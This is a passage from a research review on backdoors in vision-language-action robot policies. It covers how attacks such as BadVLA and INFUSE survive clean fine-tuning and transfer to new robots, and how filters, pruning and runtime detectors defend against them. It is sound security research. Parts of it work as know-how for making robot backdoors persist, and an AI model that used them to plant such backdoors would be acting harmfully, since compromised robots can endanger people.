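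New data that resemble the attacker's normal examples may therefore preserve the features a backdoor uses, as the film reviews did for P-Trojan, while data that resemble the trigger but teach a different response tend to weaken or redirect the backdoor, as in the decontamination experiments. In an earlier version of their tests, Zhan and colleagues allowed some overlap between the attacker's data, the user's data and the test tasks. With this overlap, the ASR after clean fine-tuning was 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% for the 3-billion one, compared with 20% and 8% when the tasks were separate. Overlap with the test tasks may also have raised the first two figures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similar training data.

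Model size has no consistent effect on backdoor persistence. For the file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues found that success rates rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. But in the separated tests by Zhan and colleagues, the largest and smallest models ended with nearly the same ASR, and the naive backdoor of Cui and colleagues survived slightly better in the smaller Qwen model. A larger language model inside a VLA is therefore not a reliable sign that its backdoors will last longer.

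### From text to movement

There is good reason to apply these findings to robots. Most VLAs contain a language model, clean data omit the trigger in both cases, and the gradient arguments about forgetting do not depend on whether a network outputs words or movements. Naive backdoors also usually weaken in both language models and robots, while P-Trojan and INFUSE, both designed to survive fine-tuning, keep most of their effect.

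LoRA provides another link, because users adapt both kinds of model with it. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* derives a condition under which a LoRA update overrides a backdoor in a simple linear classifier. The update, multiplied by a scaling factor s, is sure to do so when

s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the pretrained weights and the update, which measure how strongly each can amplify an input. ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor, and ρ_eff is how much more the update supports the correct answer than it responds to the trigger. If ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.25 and σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ, s must exceed 40. In the language models tested, the updates were much weaker than the pretrained weights, which helps explain why LoRA often left backdoors in place.

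The same comparison gives reason for caution in applying these results to robots. Several of those language models answered 75% to 86% of the new task's questions correctly before fine-tuning, so they had little left to learn from LoRA. In *BadVLA*, by contrast, the robot policies completed no tasks from a new suite before retraining. Learning the new tasks probably required stronger updates, which would make LoRA more likely to override a backdoor.

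It also matters whether the attacker tampers with the language model or with the finished VLA. If someone poisons a language model before a developer turns it into a VLA, the backdoor has to survive robot training as well. In *TwinBrainVLA*, such training almost completely destroyed a model's ability to answer questions about images. A text payload would also do nothing to a robot whose action head outputs only motor values. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker tampers with the finished VLA. The agent studies are more relevant to that case because the backdoor already produces robot actions when the user downloads the model.

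Robot datasets are also narrower than most text collections. Fine-tuning on narrow data protects a backdoor that relies on features the data never use, but learning a new task can disturb the layers the backdoor depends on. The language studies don't show which effect is stronger, since most used thousands of varied examples for fine-tuning.

Visual triggers lack one protection against fine-tuning that word triggers have. A language model stores a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary, and fine-tuning barely changes the vector of a token that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Kurita and colleagues exploited this. By contrast, a mug's pixels pass through the same vision encoder as everything else on the table, so fine-tuning on clean images can change how the model represents the mug. The mug's appearance also varies with distance, angle and lighting, while a typed trigger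 is identical every time. The file-path trigger weakens this objection somewhat by showing that a backdoor can attach to a general pattern and still survive.

Partial forgetting also looks different when movements are continuous. Language tests often have the model output its most probable token at each step. If clean training lowers the probability of a malicious token from 99% to 60%, the model still outputs it every time and the ASR does not change. The output of a continuous action head can instead change gradually. If the trigger's effect on that output falls by 40%, the arm's deviation from its course also shrinks by 40%. The weakened movements seen with INFUSE after fine-tuning may be an example. The original OpenVLA, which outputs movements as tokens, is closer to the language case.

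Language-model and robot backdoors differ most in how many times they have to work. A language-model agent can leak a password with one command, so the attacker needs only one success. If the backdoor works in 20% of independent attempts, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Repetition makes the attack harder when a robot must complete a chosen movement, because errors add up over the many predictions in an episode.

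Each movement also changes the next camera image. The arm might block the trigger from view or reach a position that the attacker's training never covered. These problems matter much less to an attacker who only wants the robot to fail, so the evidence from language models is more relevant to backdoors that disrupt a task than to those that make a robot carry out a different one.

Exact persistence figures are unlikely to carry over in either case, because they differ even between language tasks. Cui and colleagues reported 100% for P-Trojan after clean fine-tuning on film reviews. When Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their software agents, it succeeded 52% of the time after clean fine-tuning, compared with 40% for an ordinary trigger.

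## Why two studies of the same attack disagree

*BadVLA* and a later study by Zhou and colleagues planted the same type of backdoor in OpenVLA models, then trained the models further on clean LIBERO demonstrations. On suites that were new to the model, the attack success rate averaged about 93% in *BadVLA* and 31.7% in the later study.

Chance cannot explain the gap. With the trigger in view, the retrained robots in the original study completed almost no tasks, while those in Zhou and colleagues' study completed between 54.0% and 67.8%, depending on the suite. A robot that succeeds half the time would practically never fail 60 trials in a row. The two groups must have planted the backdoor or retrained the model differently.

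### The two set-ups

| | Original BadVLA study | INFUSE study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-7B with continuous actions |
| Attacker's training data | One ten-task suite | LIBERO-90 |
| User's clean data | The other three ten-task suites | All four ten-task suites |
| Trigger | Apparently a block of pixels | Unspecified for BadVLA |
| Visual projector during retraining | Unspecified | Unspecified |
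| LoRA or full training | Unspecified for retraining | Unspecified |
| Steps and learning rate | Unspecified for retraining | Unspecified |
| Tasks completed with trigger, after retraining | About 0% | 54.0% to 67.8% |

The most important rows are blank in both columns. *BadVLA* describes in detail how its developers planted the backdoor, using LoRA in both stages, but not how they later retrained the model. The instructions released with the paper don't include a retraining step either. The main text of the INFUSE study explains which modules the attacker trains, but the only detail it gives about the simulated user's training is that the data was clean.

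The known difference between the two studies is the starting point. BadVLA began with models that had each already learned one suite of ten tasks, while Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor during training on 90 tasks. This could matter because the attack works only if the model's later layers mishandle the unusual features that the trigger produces. A model trained on 90 tasks has learned to act on a wider range of features, so it may handle unusual ones better.

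That explanation seems incomplete, because it implies that the backdoor should have been weak from the start. Zhou and colleagues plot attack success before and after clean fine-tuning, and BadVLA's falls sharply, so their version of the backdoor evidently worked before fine-tuning.

The two studies may also have used different triggers. *BadVLA* appears to have used a block of pixels in its retraining test, because the success rates on the source suites match those of its pixel-block models and not those of its mug or stick models. Zhou and colleagues used everyday objects for INFUSE and may have done the same for BadVLA. Before any retraining, the type of trigger made little difference, with average attack success rates of 98.3% for the block, 97.8% for the mug and 96.1% for the stick. But a pasted block looks the same in every frame, while a mug's appearance changes with the viewing angle,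 so retraining might disturb the response to a mug more easily.

### Was the visual projector frozen?

If the retraining test repeated the attacker's second stage with new data, the projector stayed frozen, so a result above 90% would be unsurprising. The test would then represent a user who happens to freeze the module that the attacker altered.

Zhou and colleagues make a similar criticism of BadVLA, which they say unrealistically assumes that an attacker can influence the user's fine-tuning. The assumption is reasonable when a customer outsources the training, because the company doing the training can keep the projector frozen until delivery. It fails for a published checkpoint, because the user then decides what to train.

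The published descriptions do not settle whether the projector stayed frozen, but there is some evidence that it did. The released instructions for *BadVLA* contain only one procedure for training on clean data, and it freezes the perception module. Running it again on another suite would have been the easiest way to do the test. But *BadVLA* concludes from the test that the backdoor lies in deep feature representations and not in surface-level parameters that new training overwrites. That conclusion makes little sense if the relevant parameters were frozen.

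### How a backdoor in a stable module can fade

The INFUSE results for BadVLA are puzzling even on their own, because the trigger response sits in the visual projector, which Zhou and colleagues class as a stable module.

The disagreement may come partly from calling the projector "stable" because its weights changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head. A backdoor's survival depends on how far the weights moved compared with the change the attacker made. Suppose the attacker shifts the projector's weights by 0.0001 on average, and the user's training then shifts them by 0.00005 and the action head's by 0.05. The user's training has moved the projector a thousand times less than the head, but still half as far as the attacker did. If the two shifts to the projector point in opposite directions, the training could remove half of the planted change. In addition, Zhou and colleagues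 measured drift in clean models, and a tampered projector may drift further.

The *BadVLA* model failed on every task before its second training stage, evidently because tampering with the projector had changed ordinary features so much that the later layers could no longer use them. The altered weights therefore affect how the model processes every clean image. A user who trains the projector will change those weights, so the zero-gradient argument applies to this backdoor only if the projector is frozen.

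Training on new scenes may also have widened the range of features the later layers can handle, so that they tolerate the displaced features even though none of those scenes contains the trigger. This doesn't explain the disagreement by itself, because the models in the original study also learned new scenes and the trigger still stopped them almost every time. Another difference, such as the broader training on LIBERO-90, would have to contribute.

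Zhou and colleagues compared attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a model's internal processing. After clean fine-tuning, the INFUSE model still focused on the trigger, but the models with earlier backdoors no longer did. In those models, the projector may have stopped marking the trigger as unusual, or the language backbone may have learned to ignore the mark.

Measuring the cosine similarity between clean and triggered features after fine-tuning would distinguish these possibilities. The similarity fell from 0.98 to 0.21 when the attacker planted the backdoor. A return to near 0.98 would mean that the projector lost the backdoor, while a value still near 0.21 would mean that the later layers learned to work around it. Neither study reports this measurement.

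The simplest explanation for the conflict is that the projector stayed frozen in the original test, while the simulated users in the INFUSE study trained it. That would explain why the backdoor survived almost completely in the original test but was partly lost in the INFUSE study. This is a guess, because neither study documents its procedure.

### Reproductions by other groups

Two further groups have reproduced BadVLA without fine-tuning the backdoored models afterwards. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted the backdoor in OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. Average attack success on LIBERO was between 98% and 100% for every model, with either a pixel patch or a red mug as the trigger. The attack therefore reproduces on LIBERO, and the disagreement is only about what happens after clean fine-tuning.

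However, their scores are not directly comparable with the others. Li and colleagues define the success of an attack like BadVLA as 1 minus the robot's success rate with the trigger present, without comparing it to a clean model. They warn that this counts failures the robot would have made anyway, which is a serious problem for weak robots. The SpatialVLA models they backdoored with their own attack completed only 14% to 23% of LIBERO-10 tasks without a trigger, so an attack on a model that weak would score at least 77% by this measure even if the trigger did nothing.

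A reproduction on a smaller model produced much less consistent results. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested BadVLA on SmolVLA, a 450-million-parameter policy, using recordings from the low-cost SO-100 arm. The attack succeeded 38% of the time on a cube-sorting dataset and 82% of the time on a pick-and-place dataset. These rates, measured before any further fine-tuning, might suggest that BadVLA is often weak to begin with and that clean training has less to remove than the INFUSE results imply.

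But these percentages come from a test in which the robot did not attempt any tasks. Syeda and Elmahallawy showed the model 100 recorded frames with the trigger added and counted how often its first predicted action came close to a chosen "fail" action. BadVLA does not target a specific action, so it can throw the robot off course without producing an action close to the "fail" action.

Their other measurements suggest that this happened on the sorting dataset. They fitted an anomaly detector to the model's normal actions and set it to flag about 10% of them. It flagged 98% of the model's triggered actions on sorting and 99% on pick-and-place. The trigger therefore changed the robot's behaviour nearly every time on both datasets, including the one with the 38% score.

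The score also depends on the distance allowed for a match. Doubling that distance raised the success rate of one of the SmolVLA study's own attacks from 44% to 83%. The study's version of BadVLA may also differ from the original, because it reportedly poisons 20% of the demonstrations, whereas the original's second stage uses only clean ones. The SmolVLA results are weak evidence about whether BadVLA survives fine-tuning, but they are a good reason to check that a reproduced backdoor works before testing how long it lasts.

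### What the attack success rate leaves out

Both studies use the same formula, so different definitions cannot explain their disagreement. But the formula distorts both results because it mixes the effect of the trigger with the robot's general skill.

Suppose the trigger has no effect at all, and let r be the attacked model's success rate divided by the clean model's. Then Aₜ/Cₜ and A₀/C₀ both equal r, and the formula becomes

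ASR = (1 − r) × r

An attacked model with no working backdoor scores zero only if it is exactly as capable as the clean model or completely useless. One with half the clean model's skill would score 25%. The table shows what the BadVLA models that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned would score without a working backdoor, calculated from the models' success rates without the trigger.

| Suite | Reported ASR | ASR if the trigger had no effect |
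|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 41.8% | 4.4% |
| Object | 36.3% | 2.6% |
| Goal | 22.9% | 16.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 25.9% | 9.5% |
| Average | 31.7% | 8.3% |

About a quarter of the average score would have appeared without any backdoor, and on LIBERO-Goal nearly three quarters would have. In the original study, by contrast, incomplete learning of the new tasks lowered the scores. Correcting both sets of results would widen the disagreement.

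The formula also treats every failure alike, whereas Li and colleagues score general failure, freezing and completion of the attacker's plan separately. On LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA, BadVLA's pixel patch made the robot fail every time. Li and colleagues' own attack, BackdoorVLA, tries to make the robot complete a chosen sequence of movements. It succeeded in only 19.2% of trials on the same suite, and in 58.4% on average across three models and four suites.

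Small numbers of successes add another problem on real robots. INFUSE's best result on the Franka arm was an ASR of 88.9% for picking up an object and putting it in a box. The clean model succeeded 18% of the time, with or without the trigger. The attacked model also succeeded 18% of the time without the trigger, but only 2% with it:

(1 − 2/18) × (18/18) = 0.889

The main text of the INFUSE study does not give the number of trials. All the Franka success rates are whole percentages, including odd numbers such as 43% and 17%, which would fit 100 trials per rate. If so, the ASR is based on 2 successes compared with 18. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio 2/18 puts the ASR between about 53% and 97%. The true range is wider because this calculation treats the second factor, 18/18, as exact.

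The results on this task do not establish that INFUSE's backdoor survived fine-tuning better than BadVLA's. With the trigger present, the INFUSE model completed the task in 2 trials and the BadVLA model in 7. If both models were equally likely to succeed, a gap at least this large would occur about 17% of the time.

Combining the three Franka tasks gives a firmer result. Again assuming 100 trials per task, the clean model succeeded in 87 of 300 trials with the trigger present, the BadVLA model in 57 and the INFUSE model in 16. Compared with the clean model, INFUSE reduced success by an estimated 69% to 89%, and BadVLA by 12% to 51%. These ranges do not overlap, so the two attacks probably do differ on the real arm, although the size of the difference on any single task is uncertain.

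### An experiment that would settle the conflict

Researchers could resolve most of this disagreement by varying the two most likely causes separately. They would plant BadVLA with the same trigger in two sets of models, one trained on a single ten-task suite and the other on LIBERO-90. They would then fine-tune copies of each model on the same clean data for the same number of steps, freezing the visual projector in half of the copies and training it in the other half. They would also put clean models through the same training for comparison.

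The researchers would need to test each model before and after fine-tuning, with and without the trigger. With 500 trials per suite, the margin of error on a success rate near 60% would be about 4 percentage points. They should report the success rate in each condition, not only the ASR. They should also plant each backdoor several times, because Huang and colleagues found that backdoors in language-model agents can look equally strong at release but differ greatly in how long they last.

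Researchers could also find out where fine-tuning weakened the backdoor by putting the attacker's original projector back into a fine-tuned model. If the trigger stopped the robot again and ordinary performance did not drop, the user's changes to the projector had weakened the backdoor. If the robot still worked despite the trigger, the later layers had changed so that the trigger no longer disrupted them.

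If freezing the projector explains the conflict, the trigger should stop nearly every attempt in the frozen models, while the models with a trained projector should complete around 60% of their tasks. If the starting checkpoint explains it, the results should differ between the single-suite and LIBERO-90 models, whether or not the projector was frozen. If the trigger stopped nearly every attempt in all four groups, the cause would have to be something else in the INFUSE study, such as the trigger, the amount of fine-tuning or the way Zhou and colleagues implemented the attack.

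## Whether persistence extends to a different robot, new tasks and longer training

In most of these tests, the attacker and the user had the same robot, cameras and action format. People who download a generalist policy often own a different arm, and may train the policy for much longer than in the persistence tests.

### What a new robot changes

A camera in a new position shows the same mug at a different size and angle, and extra cameras add image patches that the backbone has not processed together before, so the model might no longer recognise the trigger. The action format can change too, as it did when Kim and colleagues moved OpenVLA from controlling one gripper to setting the joint angles of ALOHA's two arms. With a new action head, the model might still recognise the trigger but no longer act on it.

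Let z be the features that the action head receives on an ordinary image, and suppose the trigger changes them to z + d. If the head is a simple matrix H, the robot's action with the trigger present is

H(z + d) = Hz + Hd

Hz is the normal action and Hd is the backdoor's contribution. A user with a new robot replaces H with a new head H′ and trains it on clean demonstrations, which makes H′z correct for the new arm. If ordinary features never vary in the direction of d, this training doesn't change H′d, which depends on the new head's random initial values.

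The robot fails if H′d is large enough to push the arm off course in any direction. A new head could produce such an H′d by chance, although a head that starts with very small weights might make H′d too small.

The backdoor can produce a chosen movement only if H′d has a particular value. A random direction in three-dimensional space falls within 30 degrees of a given direction only about 7% of the time. The new head would also have to rotate the gripper correctly and close it at the right moment. A backdoor that depends on its own connection to the old head should therefore lose its chosen movement on a new robot, even if it still causes failures.

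An attacker might avoid this problem by using a trigger that imitates the features of an ordinary scene, which may be why INFUSE's backdoor persists. On a new robot, this works only if the payload makes sense for the new body. A user's demonstrations teach the new head to reach for objects, so if the payload is to reach for the mug instead of the bowl, the head could convert it into the right joint angles for an arm the attacker has never seen. It could not do the same for a payload such as turning the fourth joint by 40 degrees. Of the movements an attacker could choose, reaching for the wrong object is therefore probably the most likely to survive a change of body, but this is untested.

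Even when the robot stays the same, a backdoor can cause failure more easily than a chosen movement. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* adapted π0.5 to a real AgileX PiPER arm, using two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. When the trigger, a blue cup, was present, the robot failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials but completed the attacker's task in only 46. Without the cup, it failed its instructed task in 32 of 80. The poisoned demonstrations came from the same arm, so the backdoor was not tested with a new action head.

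Moving a software agent to a new command format is loosely comparable to changing a robot's action format. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) did this with two backdoored coding agents in *Kerkoporta*, without retraining them. Attack success fell from 97.0% to 37.3% for one agent and from 91.0% to 63.0% for the other when they were moved to a program with a different command format.

### From a simulated Franka arm to a WidowX

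The closest published test of persistence on a different robot is the SpatialVLA experiment by Zhou and colleagues. They planted the INFUSE backdoor while training the model on LIBERO-90. LIBERO's robot is a simulated Franka Emika Panda, according to *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). To simulate downstream users, Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on BridgeData, which contains recordings of a real WidowX arm, and tested it on SimplerEnv's simulated WidowX.

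The robot therefore changed between planting the backdoor and testing it. The images also changed, from simulated ones to real photographs and then to images from another simulator. Zhou and colleagues present the result as generalisation across datasets, but it is also evidence about whether the backdoor persists on a different robot.

The table gives task success after fine-tuning, in percent, first without the trigger and then with it.

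| Task | Clean model | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spoon on towel | 16.7 → 16.5 | 14.6 → 1.0 | 15.2 → 11.2 |
| Put carrot on plate | 25.0 → 24.8 | 24.0 → 0.0 | 24.4 → 16.4 |
| Stack green block on yellow block | 29.2 → 29.2 | 28.6 → 1.6 | 25.4 → 16.0 |
| Put eggplant in basket | 100.0 → 100.0 | 96.0 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 44.0 |

The clean model's poor performance on the first three tasks makes the ASR less reliable. Its success rates without the trigger match 4, 6, 7 and 24 successes in 24 trials, so the baseline may rest on only 24 trials per task. Comparing each tampered model's results with and without the trigger is safer. Across those three tasks, the trigger lowered the INFUSE model's average success from 22.4% to 0.9%, and the BadVLA model's from 21.7% to 14.5%. The tampered models' rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which would fit 500 trials per task, and with that many trials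 chance could not explain the INFUSE result.

Switching to a different robot doesn't seem to have weakened either backdoor more than switching only the tasks did. For both attacks, the average ASR on SpatialVLA lies between the results for π0.5 and OpenVLA on LIBERO, where the robot stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it is evidence that changing the robot isn't enough to erase a backdoor.

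However, the change of robot was fairly small. The Panda and the WidowX are both single arms with two-fingered grippers, and policies usually control both with the same seven numbers. Zhou and colleagues do not report replacing the part of SpatialVLA that produces actions. Replacing that part and switching to a two-armed robot with new cameras would change much more.

They also measured only whether the robot failed, and did not report whether the WidowX made movements like the malicious ones planted on the Panda. The result is consistent with the argument that a backdoor can still cause failures on a different robot, but it does not test whether the backdoor can still produce a movement the attacker chose.

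Their real-robot test involved a smaller change of hardware. It used a Franka Research 3, from the same manufacturer as LIBERO's simulated Panda. They describe the result as a successful transfer from simulation to the real world, which suggests that they planted this backdoor in simulation too. If so, the backdoor survived the change from simulated to real camera images, on a very similar arm.

### Longer training on the same tasks

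The repair test in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* shows how further clean training affects a chosen movement, putting a cup on a plate. Both the attack and the clean training used LIBERO-Spatial, so neither the robot nor the tasks changed.

| Clean training after the attack | Normal task success | Attacker's task completed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 86.4% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 steps | 94.6% | 77.4% | 0.82 |
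| 5,000 steps | 90.2% | 73.4% | 0.81 |

The last column divides the attacker's success by the robot's normal success, as a rough correction for general skill. The first 1,000 steps clearly weakened the backdoor, since the attacker's success fell while the robot's normal success hardly changed. Over the next 4,000 steps the ratio barely moved, so the further 4-point drop in the attacker's success may reflect a general loss of skill. Each rate comes from 500 episodes, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time even if the extra steps had no effect.

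Strangely, 4,000 more training steps on familiar tasks made the robot worse at them. The learning rate may have been too high, or the model may have overfitted. A user who tested the robot on normal tasks would have no reason to prefer the 5,000-step version, and might keep the 1,000-step version or not retrain at all.

These two measurements are little help in predicting how well the backdoor would survive a full round of fine-tuning, which can take 150,000 steps in the OpenVLA-OFT recipe. Very different curves fit them exactly. If the backdoor kept losing the same fraction of its success rate per step as it did between 1,000 and 5,000 steps, it would work about 11% of the time after 150,000 steps. If its success rate instead fell by another 4 percentage points with each fivefold increase in training steps, it would still work about 65% of the time.

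The attackers started from a clean checkpoint, apparently trained for 150,000 steps, and planted the backdoor with another 20,000 steps of training. The model had little left to learn, so the test is more relevant to repairing a robot than to teaching it a new task.

### A watermark designed to survive fine-tuning

Model developers sometimes want a backdoor to last. Sun and colleagues designed GuardVLA to show whether a robot policy is an unauthorised copy of a protected one. They call it a harmless backdoor because it should leave the robot's normal movements unchanged.

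The developer fine-tunes the model on camera images that contain a faint pattern encoding a secret message, then trains a replacement visual projector and a classifier to distinguish this protected model from a clean model and from one trained with other messages. To check a suspect policy, the developer swaps in these two parts and runs the policy on ordinary images. The classifier then gives the probability that the policy contains the watermark.

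Before any adaptation, the average probability was above 99.7% for watermarked models and below 1% for models without the watermark. The table shows how well the watermark persisted when Sun and colleagues changed the protected model.

| Change to the model | Task success afterwards | Watermark probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from LIBERO-10 to LIBERO-Spatial | about 99% | close to 100% |
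| Fine-tuning on LIBERO-10 with one camera view instead of two | 85% to 87% | close to 100% |
| Storing the weights with 4-bit precision | 86.4% | 100.0% |
| Distillation, which trains a student model to copy the original | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| Training specifically to defeat the detector | 86.6% | 100.0% |

The last three tests started from a model with 96.8% task success. The two fine-tuning results are the most relevant here because they show that a trace of the original training can survive both a change of tasks and the loss of a camera, which is one of the changes a new robot might bring. The distillation test was mild, since by default the student started as an exact copy of the watermarked model and trained for only 400 steps. Training against the detector lasted at most 1,500 steps.

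This is weaker evidence about malicious backdoors than the near-perfect scores suggest, because the check uses the developer's replacement projector as the trigger instead of something placed in front of the camera, and the classifier produces the response. The watermark therefore only needs to leave a recognisable trace in the weights, whereas a malicious backdoor has to recognise an object and move the arm using whatever parts the user has installed.

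A detector can also respond to differences between models other than the watermark. When Sun and colleagues used a classifier without a replacement projector, it gave a 98% watermark probability to a clean model from another source. Adding the projector reduced this to 0.01%. Fine-tuning a clean model in the same way as the watermarked one would show whether its score stays low, but Sun and colleagues do not report this comparison for the two fine-tuning tests.

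In an extension, the researchers also replaced the action head, and the watermarked model's arm then followed a distinctive path. Planted features can therefore produce a recognisable movement if someone supplies a matching action head, which an attacker normally cannot do after a user has downloaded the model. The researchers did not test whether this movement survives downstream fine-tuning.

Sun and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why the watermark should last. Let G be the largest gradient during fine-tuning and S the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With plain gradient descent, the weights can move a total distance of at most G × S. If the detector's score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and a margin Δ separates watermarked models from the others, the watermark remains detectable when

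L × G × S < Δ/2

The same reasoning would apply to a malicious backdoor if Δ measured how far the robot's response was from normal. The condition becomes harder to meet as training continues because, at a constant learning rate, ten times as many steps make S ten times as large. A backdoor might still survive when the condition fails, because the formula assumes that every step pushes in the worst direction. Sun and colleagues do not estimate L, G or Δ for their models, so the formula does not predict how many steps a watermark or a backdoor would survive.

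### Will users leave the vision encoder alone?

INFUSE's persistence depends partly on how much users change the vision encoder, and freezing it can be costly.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, measured how much performance a small policy with 48.9 million parameters loses when its vision encoder is frozen. The policy completed 97.0% of LIBERO tasks when they trained the whole model, but only 77.2% when they froze the encoder. It completed 78.1% when the encoder started from random values and was trained with the rest of the model, so the pretrained encoder helped only if it was trained further.

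Training also changed what the encoder's features contained. Chen and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict the robot's actions from the policy's visual features. The features explained 24% of the variation in the actions when the encoder was frozen and 81% after it was trained. Changes on this scale could easily disturb a planted response to a mug.

Their frozen encoder was DINOv2, which had been trained on general images, not robot data. Freezing should do less harm in a released VLA, whose encoder has usually adapted to robot scenes already, but it also hurt OpenVLA, which had been pretrained on robot data. Many users who want a capable robot will therefore probably train the encoder, especially if their cameras differ from those in the pretraining data.

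The backdoor could still survive. Training could improve how the encoder represents the user's bowls and towels but barely change its response to a mug. The SpatialVLA result suggests that this can happen if the simulated users trained the encoder, but Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether the users did.

### Conditions that published tests leave open

The existing tests each change only some of the conditions that a real user might change.

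| Test | New robot | New tasks | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA retrained on other LIBERO suites | No | Yes | Task failure |
| INFUSE on OpenVLA and π0.5 | No | Yes | Task failure |
| INFUSE on SpatialVLA | Yes | Yes | Task failure |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | No | No | Chosen movement |
| GuardVLA, LIBERO-10 to LIBERO-Spatial | No | Yes | Detector score |

None of them measures whether a chosen movement survives on a new robot, or even on new tasks with the same robot. Researchers could test this by planting two payloads in a model that controls one arm, one that makes the robot fail and one that makes it reach for a particular object. They would then fine-tune the model for another arm, keeping the old action head in some copies and replacing it in others. If the argument about payloads is right, the new head should reduce the chosen movement much more than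 the failures.

Reinforcement learning on a backdoored robot policy also appears to be untested. It left most backdoors in language-model agents intact, and robots might keep theirs even if the trigger happened to be in the training scene. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt a task several times and scores each attempt by

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

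The method learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the rewards are equal. After clean fine-tuning, the INFUSE model on OpenVLA completed 2.0% of LIBERO-Spatial tasks with the trigger in view. With eight independent attempts per group, about 85% of groups (0.98⁸) would contain no success, so the robot would get few chances to learn how to succeed despite the trigger. Rewarding partial progress, such as moving closer to the right object, could make repair easier.

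Repeated adaptation is another gap in the evidence. A laboratory might fine-tune a base checkpoint for its own robot and publish the result, which someone else then fine-tunes for a third robot. In language models, persistence through repeated updates depended on whether the attacker had designed the backdoor for them. If a robot backdoor kept 85% of its success in each round, as the one in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* did after 5,000 steps, it would keep about 61% after three rounds. But the 85% figure comes from more training on the same tasks with the same arm.

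## What a user can do about a backdoor that survives

More training on clean data is an unreliable remedy because it can leave a backdoor like INFUSE's almost intact. A user's other options depend on what they have and know. Nearly all users have the model and some clean demonstrations. A few also have a trusted copy of the base checkpoint or know the trigger, perhaps because the robot has already misbehaved when it was present.

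### Filtering images and pruning neurons

The easiest defences degrade the camera image before it reaches the model, to try to destroy the trigger. Zhou and colleagues tried JPEG compression and random noise on OpenVLA models that still carried the INFUSE backdoor after clean fine-tuning. They also tried resetting some of the models' modules. The table shows the result for each defence at its strongest setting.

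| Defence | Normal task success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| JPEG compression, 20% quality | 90.8% | 87.5% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.08 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Reset of 20% of modules | 93.2% | 90.4% |

The filters did little, which isn't surprising because a blue mug is still recognisable in a heavily compressed photograph. Fu and colleagues applied the same two filters to their own reproduction of INFUSE, and with the trigger present, the robot failed all 2,000 attempts under each filter. The noise also lowered normal success on LIBERO-10 from 92.6% to 85.0%, so adding it would make the robot worse at its normal tasks while giving the user almost no protection.

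Fine-pruning tries to remove the backdoor by changing the model's weights. In the original version, which was designed for classifiers, the user runs the model on clean data and disables the least active neurons, because these may respond only to the trigger. The user then fine-tunes the model on clean data to recover accuracy lost to pruning.

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested pruning that removes neurons with large weights. Their trigger is the arm's starting joint position, which a maintenance technician could set and image filters can't remove. Attack success stayed above 90% as they pruned up to 10% of the neurons, while the robot's normal performance fell. However, they count every failed task as a successful attack, so a robot damaged by pruning would show a high attack success rate even if its backdoor were gone.

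In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, pruning an INFUSE model removed more than half of the robot's skill but left the backdoor working. The pruned model completed 77 of 179 LIBERO-Object tasks without the trigger and none of 149 with it. On LIBERO-Spatial, the pruned model failed all 500 tasks even without the trigger, so the test could not show whether the backdoor remained.

### Detecting the trigger while the robot runs

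A user who can't remove a backdoor may still be able to detect it when it activates. Runtime detectors compare the model's internal activity with activity recorded during normal runs. They don't need examples of the trigger, but the user needs access to the model's internal states, which is possible with downloaded weights.

TrustVLA, the defence that Fu and colleagues built, estimates how uncertain the model is about each image patch at each layer. It passes the patch's internal features through the layer that normally scores words, then adds up the exponentials of all the scores to get the total evidence E. With V words in the vocabulary,

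uncertainty = V / (E + 2V)

Uncertainty varies from patch to patch in an ordinary scene, but in backdoored models the trigger makes it almost uniform. Fu and colleagues suggest that the trigger adds the same amount of evidence to every patch. For example, if two patches have evidence of V and 8V, their uncertainties are 0.33 and 0.10. If the trigger adds 20V to both, the uncertainties fall to 0.043 and 0.033, and the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.01.

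TrustVLA combines this signal with two others into one score and flags any image whose score is above the normal range. To find the cause, it picks out patches that receive relatively more attention in the late layers, hides small groups of them (at most 16 of 256 patches) and checks whether the score returns to normal. If it does, TrustVLA fills in the hidden region from its surroundings and the robot continues with the edited image. If hiding any of the groups fails to bring the score back to normal, the robot should stop.

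In tests on INFUSE models after clean fine-tuning, TrustVLA flagged all 2,000 runs with the trigger and none of the 2,000 without it. It also raised task success in runs with the trigger from zero to 86.6% on LIBERO-10 and to between 93.4% and 97.4% on the other suites. Monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds to predictions that took a little over 100 milliseconds.

Results on a physical arm were less complete. A π0.5 policy with a BadVLA backdoor stacked blocks successfully in 28 of 30 trials without the trigger and 1 of 30 with it. TrustVLA raised the success rate with the trigger to 24 of 30.

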